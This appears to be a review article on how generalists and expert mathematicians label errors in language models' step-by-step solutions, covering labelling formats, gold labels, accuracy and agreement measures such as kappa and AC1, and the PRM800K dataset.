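# Generalists and experts as labelers of errors in mathematical reasoning steps

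## What step labelling asks of a person

In step labelling, a person reads a language model's solution to a mathematics problem one step at a time and decides whether each step is right. Language models usually write out their reasoning before they give an answer. A step label is the person's verdict on one step, usually "correct" or "incorrect".

A program can compare final answers far more cheaply than people can label steps, but this misses many faulty steps. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians check model-generated solutions to problems from four collections. In the olympiad-level collection Omni-MATH, the mathematicians found a faulty step in about half of the solutions whose final answer was right. Many proofs also have no final answer to compare.

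Developers use step labels to train process reward models, and to test those models and other automatic checkers. A process reward model takes a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step, normally with the probability that the step is correct. Developers then use the scores to rank candidate solutions, to steer a search through possible next steps, or as rewards in reinforcement learning (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Process Reward Models*).

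In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities, estimated by a model, that each step was correct. Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.1 give about 0.09, so one low probability is enough to give the whole solution a low score. The method works only if the model assigns low probabilities to the steps that are actually wrong, which it learns to do from the labels.

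Developers can also label steps automatically by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the known answer. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic labels can still be worse than human ones, and newer work such as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still treats ProcessBench's human labels as the correct answers.

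### A worked example

One ProcessBench problem asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open-source model, wrote a solution in five steps. ProcessBench numbers steps from 0, and in shortened form they run:

- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
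- Step 3: Cosine is even, meaning cos(−θ) = cos θ. So cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
- Step 4: So n = 28.

The first error is in step 2, where the formula lacks a minus sign. The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. At θ = 30°, for example, the left side of the model's formula is √3/2, but the right side, cos 150°, is −√3/2.

This error is easy to miss. The sentence before the formula is true, since the graph of cosine is symmetric about 180°, but that symmetry gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which for 208° yields the correct answer, 152°. The false formula also looks familiar because it is true for sine. The subtraction in step 2 is correct too, since 180 − 208 = −28.

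Step 3 then states a true fact about cosine and applies it correctly, and step 4 reads off the result. A labeler who checks only whether each line follows from the one above will find no error from step 3 onwards. A sharper labeler might notice that cos 208° is negative while cos 28° is positive, and conclude that 28 cannot be the answer. This is a good check, but it shows only that the solution contains an error, so the labeler still has to go back and find the step that introduced it.

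### The forms the task takes

Some projects want a label on every step, others only the position of the first error, and others a verdict on a whole proof.

Labelling every step becomes difficult once a solution contains an error. Zheng and colleagues describe a solution that computes x = 2 where x should be 3. Later steps can follow every rule of algebra but use the wrong number, so it is debatable whether to call them correct. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, set a rule for such cases. Their labelers judged 1,860 steps in 200 model solutions to recent contest problems, nearly all at olympiad level, and marked a step incorrect if it depended in any way on an incorrect one. In an example from their guidelines, one step claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and the next adds 5 to get 8. Both steps count as incorrect, even though 3 + 5 is 8.

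The same labelers had to check that the conditions of every cited theorem held and that any case dismissed as "similar" to an earlier one really was. If a proof left out a case, they had no written step to mark, a difficulty mentioned in the guidelines. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and up to four hours.

Asking only for the first error avoids the argument about later steps. The labeler gives the error's position or reports that there is none. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual training target. For a solution of T steps, the label is a number j from 1 to T + 1, where T + 1 means "no error", and training raises the probability that the model assigns to j. Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first error partly to hold down cost. They point out that without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct already amounts to looking for its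 first mistake.

Marking the first major mistake in a solution can be enough to label every step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, counted every step before that mistake as correct and everything from there on as incorrect, and so got 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. But if the labeler marks the wrong step, other labels can be wrong too. In the cosine problem, a labeler who sees that 28 cannot be right but blames step 4 has labeled step 2 as correct, and a model trained on that label is given the false identity as an example of good reasoning.

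Whole proofs can be graded at different levels of detail. The judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) marked each proof correct or incorrect and wrote down why. They could flag a judgment as uncertain, and did so for fewer than 3% of proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) uses the 0 to 7 scale of the major contests, on the grounds that a binary verdict loses too much information.

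In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) label each proof with a verdict and the positions of its errors. Their experts keep reading after small slips and separate *recoverable* errors, which a minor correction repairs, from *fatal* ones, which invalidate the argument. Kong, Wu and colleagues object to first-error labelling because the earliest slip in a model's proof is often not the one that determines whether the proof holds.

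They give an example where this matters. A model tries to prove that, of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. In step 5 it mixes two sign conventions for the direction perpendicular to the curve, which is easy to fix. In step 9 it notes that the circle is the only curve where the perimeter is stationary (small changes to the curve have no first-order effect) and concludes that the circle is the minimum. This error is fatal to the proof, because being stationary is necessary for a minimum but not sufficient, and the model has never shown that a minimum exists. A labeler following a strict first-error rule would report step 5 and stop, so the data would omit the error in step 9.

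The cosine solution is less contentious, yet the same labeler with the same opinion of it would still hand in quite different things:

| Instruction to the labeler | What the labeler hands in for the cosine solution |
|---|---|
| Label every step; anything built on an error is incorrect | Correct, correct, incorrect, incorrect, incorrect |
| Give the position of the first error | 2 |
| Label steps in order and stop at the first incorrect one | Correct, correct, incorrect |
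| Judge the whole solution and say why | Incorrect, with a note about the missing minus sign |
| Separate fatal from recoverable errors | First fatal error: 2; recoverable errors: none |

The form of the task also affects how hard it is, at least for AI checkers. Pandit and colleagues tested checkers on three of these forms, using the same solutions and the same human labels as the answer key. They scored each checker by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on incorrect ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 86 when it labelled steps, 90 when its step labels were reduced to one verdict per solution, and 70 when it had to identify the first error. People may not show the same pattern. Still, if one labeler scores 90% on one form and another scores 70% on a different form, we can't tell from those scores which labeler is better.

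### Who does the labelling

The labelers fall into four groups, and the differences between them are what a project pays for.

- A **generalist** has had training and screening for the task but no graduate study of mathematics.
- A **graduate mathematician** has, or is studying for, a graduate degree in mathematics or a close field. The ProcessBench labelers, with doctoral-level expertise, belong here.
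- A **competition expert** has a record in olympiad-level contests, as contestant, coach or grader.
- A **field specialist** is a mathematician who does research in the area the problem comes from. *QEDBench* (2026), a study of how well automatic graders match human ones on university-level proofs, recruited 48 evaluators and gave them only problems from the areas in which they publish.

The groups overlap, since many former contestants go on to doctorates. Membership in the last group depends on the problem as much as on the person, so a number theorist counts as a graduate mathematician when reading a proof about differential equations.

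### Four things called expertise

"Expert" is a loose word for a labeler, because it covers four things that do not always come together.

One requirement is knowing the mathematics. The labeler of the cosine solution has to know the identity or know enough to test it, and the labeler of the circle proof has to know that a stationary curve need not be a minimum.

Being able to solve the problem also matters a good deal, even though the labeler only has to read a solution that is already written. Zheng and colleagues found that even doctoral-level labelers became hesitant when they were unsure how the problem should be solved, which slowed them down and made their labels worse. The project therefore gave them correct reference solutions to read alongside the model's. Lightman and colleagues supplied the final answer but withheld reference solutions because they feared biasing labelers towards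 one route. Either kind of help can make up for some of the solving ability that a labeler lacks.

Research on teaching suggests that finding errors may be a skill of its own. Ball, Thames and Phelps (2008), in *Content Knowledge for Teaching*, studied the mathematics that teachers use in their work. *A Theory of Mathematical Knowledge for Teaching* assigns calculating a multi-digit product and analysing the errors in someone else's calculation to two different kinds of mathematical knowledge. This work concerns teachers and schoolwork, so it is only suggestive for people who read machine-written olympiad proofs, but it gives a reason not to assume that the best solver is the best labeler.

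Labelers also have to learn the labelling rules, which mathematical knowledge doesn't supply. Two excellent mathematicians could agree completely about a step and still label it differently. A mathematician who has never seen the *Hard2Verify* guidelines could reasonably mark 3 + 5 = 8 as correct. The scheme of Lightman and colleagues is harder to guess. They let labelers call a step positive, negative or neutral, and their paper describes "neutral" in two ways. In the main text it covers ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix it covers steps that are correct, reasonable and easy to verify but make no progress towards the solution.

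The last requirement is care, which means checking the ninth step as closely as the first. Uesato and colleagues gave a fifth of their solutions to more than one labeler and threw out the work of those who agreed poorly with the others. Between this work and problems that labelers had flagged as ambiguous, they discarded about 20% of their data. Lightman and colleagues kept testing labelers throughout the project and removed those whose quality fell too far. People don't usually lose mathematical knowledge during a project, so much of that decline was presumably due to inattention.

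A degree certifies that a person knows the mathematics they studied and has some ability to solve problems in those areas, while a medal certifies that they can solve contest problems and know the fairly elementary mathematics these require. Neither certifies that they know a project's rules or will stay careful through a long solution. Zheng and colleagues required their doctoral-level recruits to complete a tutorial and take a proficiency examination, which gives some direct support for this claim about degrees. The claim about medals rests on reasoning alone. Former contest graders may be a partial exception, because they have practised applying someone else's marking scheme.

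Anyone who staffs a labelling project, or has to judge its labels, therefore needs to know how much expertise is worth hiring and which errors require it. Catching the cosine error takes school trigonometry and the habit of trying θ = 30°, and a professor who skims will miss it. But a careful reader who has never met a problem without a minimum could reread step 9 of the circle proof several times without noticing the gap.

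## How to test a labeler's accuracy and agreement

To find out whether a labeler would notice the gap in step 9 of the circle proof, the people running a project have to give the labeler steps whose correct labels they already know. A gold label is the label they treat as true when they score labelers. But whoever produced the gold label may have missed the same gap.

### Where gold labels come from

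The quickest way to get an answer key is to have a researcher label some steps. The project then scores everyone else against those labels, as Lightman and colleagues did in the screening test for PRM800K, their published set of step labels. The key will follow the project's rules, since the researcher usually wrote them, but it will also contain the researcher's mistakes. Even keys that look authoritative can contain many errors. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, and concluded that 16 of the supplied answers were incorrect or made no physical sense.

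For consensus gold labels, several people label the same steps and the majority label becomes the gold label. This removes slips that only one person makes, but it keeps any mistake that most of the panel makes, which raises the score of anyone who makes the same mistake. Suppose three generalists label 1,000 steps, of which 100 are wrong, and all three miss the same 20 because catching them requires a theorem that none of them has studied. Those 20 steps then have the gold label "correct". A field specialist who judges all 1,000 steps perfectly scores 98%, with 20 apparent false alarms, while a fourth generalist who misses the same 20 steps but gets the rest right scores 100%.

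Errors in the consensus matter most when a project uses accuracy scores to decide whose work to keep. *MathDebugger* (2025), a dataset of errors in synthetic mathematics problems and answers, had two reviewers check every label and discarded the work of anyone whose accuracy against the adjudicated consensus fell below 90%. This rule removes careless labelers, but it would also remove a perfect labeler if the consensus were wrong on more than 10% of the items.

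In adjudication, two people label independently and a third settles their disagreements. *QEDBENCH* used this method for its university-level proofs whenever two suitable graders were available. The graders in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* instead discussed any proof on which their marks differed by more than one point out of seven. Neither method catches a mistake that both people make, because only disagreements prompt a second look.

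The person who settles disagreements can also lean towards a preferred answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer, two people checked 500 of the paper's own labels. They disagreed about 13, and 12 of those disagreements were settled in favour of the label that matched the paper's own. The paper acknowledges that this could raise the measured agreement by up to 12 in 500. Yeadon and colleagues took more care when comparing labels from physicists with labels from a debate between AI models, because their lead author settled the differences without seeing which set each label came from. Even so, the lead author's judgment determined the label for 16 of the 24 solutions in which a correct answer hid an error, and accurate reference labels matter most in these cases.

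To plant an error, a researcher takes a correct solution and makes one step wrong. The researcher then knows where the error is, provided the original solution really was correct. But an inserted flaw need not resemble the errors that models make, as Yeadon and colleagues point out. Deleting a minus sign from an identity is easy and produces something much like the cosine error, but it would take more imagination to plant a proof that never establishes that a minimum exists. Later steps may also still use the original result, so a labeler can find the error by noticing the mismatch, without understanding the mathematics. A high score on planted errors is therefore evidence of how well a labeler finds the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

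### Measuring accuracy

Suppose the gold labels are right, and a labeler reads 1,000 steps of which 100 are wrong:

| | Labeler marks it incorrect | Labeler marks it correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step is incorrect | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Step is correct | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of incorrect steps that the labeler marks incorrect: 70 / 100 = 70%.
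- **Specificity** is the share of correct steps that the labeler marks correct: 855 / 900 = 95%.
- **Precision** is the share of the labeler's "incorrect" marks that are right: 70 / (70 + 45) = 61%.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all steps that the labeler gets right: (70 + 855) / 1,000 = 92.5%.

A labeler who checks 1,000 steps, 100 of which contain errors, can be 92.5% accurate while missing 30 of the errors and being wrong in about two of every five flags. Marking every step correct without reading any of them would score 90%.

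Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is harder to inflate. It is 82.5% for the labeler and 50% for the person who reads nothing. The harmonic mean of the two rates, which Pandit and colleagues use for AI checkers, is stricter and gives about 81% and zero. But no single number shows whether a labeler tends to miss errors or raise false alarms. Missed errors train a process reward model to treat false steps as good reasoning, while false alarms train it to avoid valid steps.

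The labeler in the table flagged 115 steps although only 100 were wrong, so the flags also overstate how often the model goes wrong. A project that knows a labeler's sensitivity and specificity can correct the total:

true share of errors = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.115 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10, which is right. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) applied this correction to an AI judge that decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a paper. The judge had found 61 of 70 matching pairs and rejected 91 of 94 non-matching ones, a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. The method corrects only the overall rate and doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

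Small error rates per step also add up over a solution. A labeler with 98% specificity marks 2% of correct steps as incorrect. If these false alarms are independent, the chance that a correct ten-step solution has none is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so around 18% of such solutions have at least one step marked incorrect. At the 95% specificity in the table, the figure is 40%. Ten steps is a realistic length, since the solutions in *Hard2Verify* averaged a little over nine. Fewer solutions are affected if the false alarms cluster, for example because the labeler misreads some notation and flags it throughout one solution.

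When a project asks only for the first error, a false alarm before that error makes the answer wrong, even if the labeler would have recognised the real error later. Yeadon and colleagues sort AI checkers' answers into four outcomes: a flag before the first true error, on it, after it, or no flag at all. Sorting human labelers' answers this way would also be useful. Someone who often flags too early may be applying too strict a rule, which an hour of training might fix, but someone who flags too late has accepted a false step.

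### Measuring agreement

Gold labels are expensive, so many projects report only how often their labelers agree. Raw agreement is the share of steps to which two people give the same label. If nearly every step is correct, two people who label at random but usually choose "correct" will agree most of the time, and kappa tries to allow for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives Cohen's formula for two labelers:

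kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

In Cohen's kappa, Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected if each labeler assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two labelers.

Suppose two labelers check the same 1,000 steps, each with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, and make their mistakes independently. Each flags 11.5% of steps. By chance they would both flag a step 1.3% of the time and both pass it 78.3% of the time, so Pe is about 0.80. They actually agree on 87% of steps, so kappa is (0.8725 − 0.7965) / (1 − 0.7965), or about 0.37. On the usual verbal scale this is only "fair", even though each labeler is right 92.5% of the time.

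Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how consistently readers interpret medical scans, gives a formula for this estimate. With two labels, it reduces to 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that get one of the labels. When one label dominates, this estimate is close to zero, whereas kappa's is close to one.

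The next table keeps the same two labelers, with the same skill, and changes only how many of the steps are wrong:

| Incorrect steps in the set | Accuracy of each | Precision of each | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 12% | 90% | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 92.5% | 61% | 87% | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 82.5% | 93% | 74% | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Every measure except sensitivity and specificity depends on the mix of correct and incorrect steps. So if one study reports a kappa of 0.45 and another 0.08, their labelers may still be equally good.

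This collapse occurred in the study by Kim and colleagues. They asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A second scientist independently judged the criticisms for 27 of the papers. In 84.7% of 568 cases, the two scientists agreed on whether a human reviewer's criticism was correct, but kappa was 0.12, while AC1 was 0.81.

Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to the "kappa paradox", in which kappa is low despite high agreement because one label dominates, and they use AC1 as their main measure. This is standard advice, and one label does dominate here, but the low kappa is still useful to a labelling project because it reflects how rarely the two scientists agreed that a criticism was incorrect. If both rejected criticisms about equally often, the published figures imply that they rejected the same criticism in only about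 11 cases and disagreed in about 87. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed about one time in five. Nearly all of their agreement was on criticisms that both accepted.

An imbalance alone doesn't make kappa low. For *CrowdMath* (2026), a dataset of online discussions about mathematical research, two experts labeled 298 posts with categories such as "proof" and "erroneous". Most posts received none of the main labels, and chance agreement was 0.88, higher than the roughly 0.83 implied by the figures for the Nature-family reviews. Yet kappa was 0.89, because the experts agreed on 16 of the 20 posts to which at least one of them gave a main label. A project that looks for rare errors should report agreement on the steps that at least one person flagged, alongside kappa or AC1.

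Words like "substantial" and "almost perfect" are best ignored. They come from a scale for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1. Kim and colleagues do apply it, calling an AC1 of 0.81 "almost perfect".

How a question is asked can change agreement as much as the choice of measure does. In a pilot, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators read the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first false one, or 64% counting answers one step apart as agreement. The annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an idea and then drops it, and they needed a rule for such cases.

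### Agreement is not accuracy

Two labelers can agree completely and both be wrong. The three generalists who missed the same 20 steps would have a kappa of 1 if they agreed on everything else. Majority voting has the same weakness, because it corrects a mistake only when most of the labelers avoid it.

*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* shows how often AI checkers can all miss an error. The 2026 paper compares eight AI votes on each proof with human judgments. People found a substantive error in 7.5% of 150 proofs that all eight votes had passed. When the vote was seven to one in favor of passing, they found such errors in 30% of proofs, so a single vote against was well worth investigating. People may be less likely than repeated AI checks to miss the same errors, but those who learned mathematics from similar courses will surely share some blind spots.

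*Beyond Agreement* (2025), a review of how researchers label educational data, reports that high agreement can conceal superficial judgments when the annotators share a bias or don't know the subject. It also cites a project in which kappa rose from 0.486 to 0.851 after expert annotators discussed their differences. The discussion probably improved the final labels, but the labels were no longer independent, so the 0.851 is little evidence of how well these annotators would agree on the next item. Anyone reading an agreement figure should check whether the project calculated it before or after discussion.

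### A fair comparison of groups

To compare generalists with graduate mathematicians, competition experts or field specialists, a project would have to give every group the same steps, because topic alone can greatly affect agreement. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), people judged whether two solutions to a problem took the same approach, and they agreed 91% of the time in algebra but 67% in geometry and in counting and probability.

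The groups would also need the same rules, the same aids and the same time per solution. If only the generalists see a reference solution, their score reflects both their own ability and the help it gave them. A project could run the test twice, with and without the aid, since an aid may help one group more than another.

The hardest requirement to meet is an answer key that is independent of every group. One workable method is to collect every flag, remove the names, and pass the flags to adjudicators who took no part in the labeling. The adjudicators should give a reason that an outsider can check, such as a counterexample. For example, anyone can confirm the missing minus sign in the cosine formula by substituting θ = 30°, regardless of who flagged it. The adjudicators should also reread a sample of the steps that nobody flagged, because all the groups may have missed the same error.

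The test needs many wrong steps. With 100 wrong steps, a measured sensitivity of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points, so a group that scores 77% may be no better than one that scores 70%. The real uncertainty is larger because steps from the same solution tend to be similarly easy or hard to judge. Each group also needs several people, or the test will compare individuals rather than generalists and experts.

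Published studies differ on almost all of these points, so their scores can't be compared directly. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) had people review an AI judge's verdict and reasons for each step while seeing the correct final answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) had annotators correct labels that were already filled in. This saves effort, but an annotator who accepts every label without checking looks accurate whenever the original label was right. *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024) had schoolteachers read students' work.

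| Source | Who labeled | What they judged | Aids, training and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | Mostly people with advanced degrees | Every step of model solutions to contest problems | Official solutions; three rounds of review |
| *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* | Experts | Whole proofs, from 0 to 7 | Reference solutions, a marking scheme and an optional AI judgment |
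| *MathDebugger* | Science and engineering graduate students | The earliest error in an answer | Calculators and reference materials; two reviewers per label |
| *Beyond the First Error* | People with bachelor's or graduate degrees | An AI judge's verdict on each step | The correct answer and the AI judge's reasons |
| *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* | The paper's authors, with or studying for advanced degrees | Steps in a model's reasoning | Labels already filled in; several rounds of training |
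| *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* | Schoolteachers | The wrong step in a student's solution | One interactive practice problem |

### The nearest thing to a direct test

Searches of the preprint literature up to October 2026 found no study that gives the same mathematical steps to two or more of the four groups and scores each group against an independent key. The searches did not cover education journals, which may well contain one. Two recent papers propose similar comparisons for future work. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* suggests examining how agreement varies with annotators' mathematical backgrounds, and *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) suggests comparing how students, competition coaches and research mathematicians rate proof quality.

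*ROSCOE* (2022), an early project on scoring step-by-step reasoning, covers a similar subject but has a different design. The project had difficulty getting accurate labels from anonymous crowd workers, even at more than $30 an hour, and used five experts instead. That experience is useful, but anonymous crowd workers differ from generalists whom a project has trained and screened.

The closest design comes from outside mathematics. In *MSCINLI*, Sadat and Caragea (2024) took pairs of sentences from computer science papers and asked whether the second sentence restated or specified the first, followed from it, contrasted with it, or had no close connection to it. They hired three experts with a background in the relevant fields and three non-experts with no background in any of them. Both groups received the same training, earned $0.60 per pair, and labeled the same random sample.

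The experts averaged 89.1% accuracy (standard deviation 1.1 points) and the non-experts 79.5% (standard deviation 4.8 points). These standard deviations appear to describe the spread among the three people in each group. If so, with groups that small, the best non-expert could have scored at most about 86% and the weakest expert no less than about 87%, so the groups did not overlap. The four labels were equally common in the test set, so nobody could score well by favouring one of them.

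The answer key is less satisfactory. It came from the majority vote of three computer science undergraduates, whom Sadat and Caragea picked from seven because they agreed most with one of the authors during training. None of the three was in either group tested, but their background was closer to the experts', so some of the ten-point gap may reflect the experts' similarity to them. Sadat and Caragea also dropped the roughly 12% of pairs on which the majority disagreed with an automatic label based on linking words such as "therefore". That probably removed many of the hardest pairs, and keeping them might have widened or narrowed the gap.

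Sentence pairs are also very different from proofs, because they have no chain of reasoning to follow and no rare error to find. These non-experts had no background in the subject, whereas a generalist on a mathematics project would normally know some school mathematics. The ten-point gap therefore shouldn't be applied to step labels. The difference in spread is more suggestive for anyone hiring. If generalists vary as much as these non-experts did, a project would gain more from testing each generalist before giving them work than from testing each expert.

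## When trained generalists are good enough

The most obvious evidence about generalists comes from PRM800K, the step labels that Lightman and colleagues published in 2023. The labelers read model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, and labeled each step positive, negative or neutral. They produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The researchers then dropped the labels collected only for quality control and those from tasks a labeler could not complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They don't say how many labels they dropped for each reason, so we can't tell from the missing quarter how often the problems were too hard for the labelers.

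In the first phase, which supplied about 5% of the data, labelers rated several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, and labelers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. In the second phase, labelers read complete model-written solutions, stopping at the first negative step. In each of this phase's ten rounds, the researchers picked wrong-answer solutions that their current process reward model scored highly, had people label them, and retrained the reward model on the results. As a result, only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in the right answer.

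Labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. The answer alone was a great help because about six in seven of the solutions ended in a wrong answer. A labeler who reached the end of one of these without flagging anything would see that its answer did not match the correct one and know they had missed something.

The steps were also short, because the researchers had trained the model to write one step per line. In one solution in the paper, the model has to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The model calls the numerator x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and simplifies this to 5x = 2(3x − 7) and then 5x = 6x − 14. Anyone who remembers school algebra can check each line in seconds. They can also substitute the known answer, 14, into each equation. The last one becomes 70 =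 84 − 14, which is true. If an equation were false for x = 14, the error would be on that line or an earlier one.

### What a 75% bar guarantees

Before the second phase, Lightman and colleagues tested every labeler on 30 questions in which they had already marked the steps that a labeler could reasonably call incorrect. They admitted only people who agreed with their labels at least 75% of the time. In each later round, they mixed another 10 to 20 check problems at random into the ordinary work. They used the results to remove labelers whose quality had slipped and to write teaching material about common mistakes.

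Thirty questions is a short test. If the 75% refers to whole questions, a labeler needs 23 out of 30, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of passing:

| Share of such questions the labeler gets right in the long run | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4% |
| 70% | 28% |
| 75% | 51% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 99% |

The test keeps out most poor labelers and almost never rejects a very good one. For labelers in between, the result depends largely on chance. The test admits more than a quarter of those whose long-run rate is 70% and rejects about a quarter of those at 80%. Someone who scores exactly 23 could have a long-run rate between about 59% and 88%.

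An entrance test with more questions would separate weaker labelers from stronger ones more reliably. With 120 questions, a labeler at 70% would pass about one time in seven, and a labeler at 80% more than nine times in ten. This is a good reason to keep testing labelers after the entrance test by hiding check problems in their work, as the PRM800K project did.

The questions test whether a labeler finds the bad steps, so the bar also doesn't mean that 75% of step labels are right. Suppose a labeler exactly at the bar picks the wrong step in one faulty solution out of four. PRM800K has about eleven labels per solution, and a misplaced flag usually makes one or two of them wrong, so perhaps 2% to 5% of all this person's labels would be wrong. But a quarter of their "incorrect" labels, which teach a process reward model what an error looks like, would be on the wrong step. The bar was a minimum,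 so the labelers who passed may have been much better than this.

### How good the PRM800K labels are

Lightman and colleagues thank "the team at Scale", a data-labelling company, and "the many data-labelers who created PRM800K". Their account of the data collection doesn't give the labelers' education, the share who passed the screening test, or how often two labelers agreed. The project trained and screened its labelers, but some may have had graduate degrees in mathematics. Using PRM800K as evidence about generalists therefore means assuming that its labelers were generalists, which is reasonable given the level of the problems.

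An independent relabelling of a random sample would show how many of PRM800K's labels are wrong, but a brief search of preprints found no such audit. *VersaPRM* (2025), which used an AI model to label reasoning in many subjects, reports a manual check of 30 questions. The checkers agreed with 83% of the solutions that the AI labeler had passed, and the paper calls this accuracy comparable to that of hand-labelled datasets such as PRM800K. However, the check covered only VersaPRM's own labels, so it can't replace an audit of PRM800K.

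There is indirect evidence that the PRM800K labels are useful. Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on them and used it to choose among many candidate solutions to each problem. On 500 MATH problems held out of training, the chosen solution had the right final answer 78% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the model scored 73%. Picking the most common answer to these exam questions scored 61%, and a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right scored 64%, although its training set was about ten times larger.

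Labels full of errors would probably not produce this result. Still, the scores depend only on final answers, so they would barely change if labelers accepted bad reasoning that led to a right answer. A model can also average out scattered mistakes in its training labels much more easily than a mistake that most labelers share.

The error rate does matter for training. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) randomly flipped some of the PRM800K labels and trained new models on the altered data. Models that score each step directly, as Lightman and colleagues' did, were highly sensitive to the flipped labels, while models that first write out a check of the step were more robust. Random flips only crudely imitate human error, though, because people make most of their mistakes on the hard steps.

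### Disagreement over grade-school arithmetic

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* involves much easier mathematics. Uesato and colleagues used grade-school word problems from GSM8K and showed labelers a reference solution next to the model's, which made the task about as easy as step labelling gets. The labelers had to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution.

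The labelers still disagreed a good deal about which solutions contained an error. To compare ten models, Uesato and colleagues had two people label each of 200 solutions per model, all with the right final answer. For one model, both people found an error in 4.8% of the solutions, and at least one did in 18.0%. They gave the same verdict on about 87% of solutions, but kappa was only about 0.35, assuming they flagged errors equally often. Across all ten models, when at least one person flagged a solution, both did less than a fifth of the time.

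One of the errors in the paper suggests why. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model works out that he uses 6 a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by 2 to get 12. The arithmetic and the answer are right, but the quoted statement is nonsense, and Uesato and colleagues count it as an error. A labeler could easily read it as "2 days in the period" and let it pass, or not notice it at all.

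A professor would have no advantage here. A written rule about garbled wording or a second reading would probably do more to improve the labels. Uesato and colleagues settled each disagreement themselves for the 162 solutions they used to validate their reward models.

People can disagree even about whether the arithmetic in a step is correct. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), eight annotators judged steps from a weak open-source model, Falcon-40B, on GSM8K and two non-mathematical datasets. They judged separately whether each step was relevant, consistent with earlier steps, arithmetically accurate and correct overall. Agreement varied widely between annotators on all four questions, even though the researchers had clarified the guidelines after seeing the same problem in a pilot. The researchers suspect that people reason in different styles. For a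 question as narrow as arithmetic, uneven attention and different readings of the instructions seem at least as likely to explain the disagreement.

### Crowd workers and schoolteachers

Higher pay doesn't fix this by itself. The anonymous crowd workers in the *ROSCOE* project were inaccurate even at more than $30 an hour. The labelling scheme was also demanding, because it covered several kinds of reasoning besides mathematics and had nine types of error, including arithmetic mistakes, missing steps, repetition and failures of common sense.

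Daheim, Macina and colleagues had better results with schoolteachers in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*. They recruited the teachers through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and paid them at least $20 an hour. They accepted only native English speakers with at least 500 earlier submissions and an approval rate above 98%. The teachers had taught for an average of 12 years.

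The "student" solutions came from language models. The researchers had GPT-3.5 attempt each GSM8K problem 50 times and kept the most common wrong solution, then added correct solutions for balance. The teachers, who could see a reference solution, marked the first wrong step, put the error into one of eight categories and described it. The dataset has 1,002 solutions to 612 problems, with about six steps per solution.

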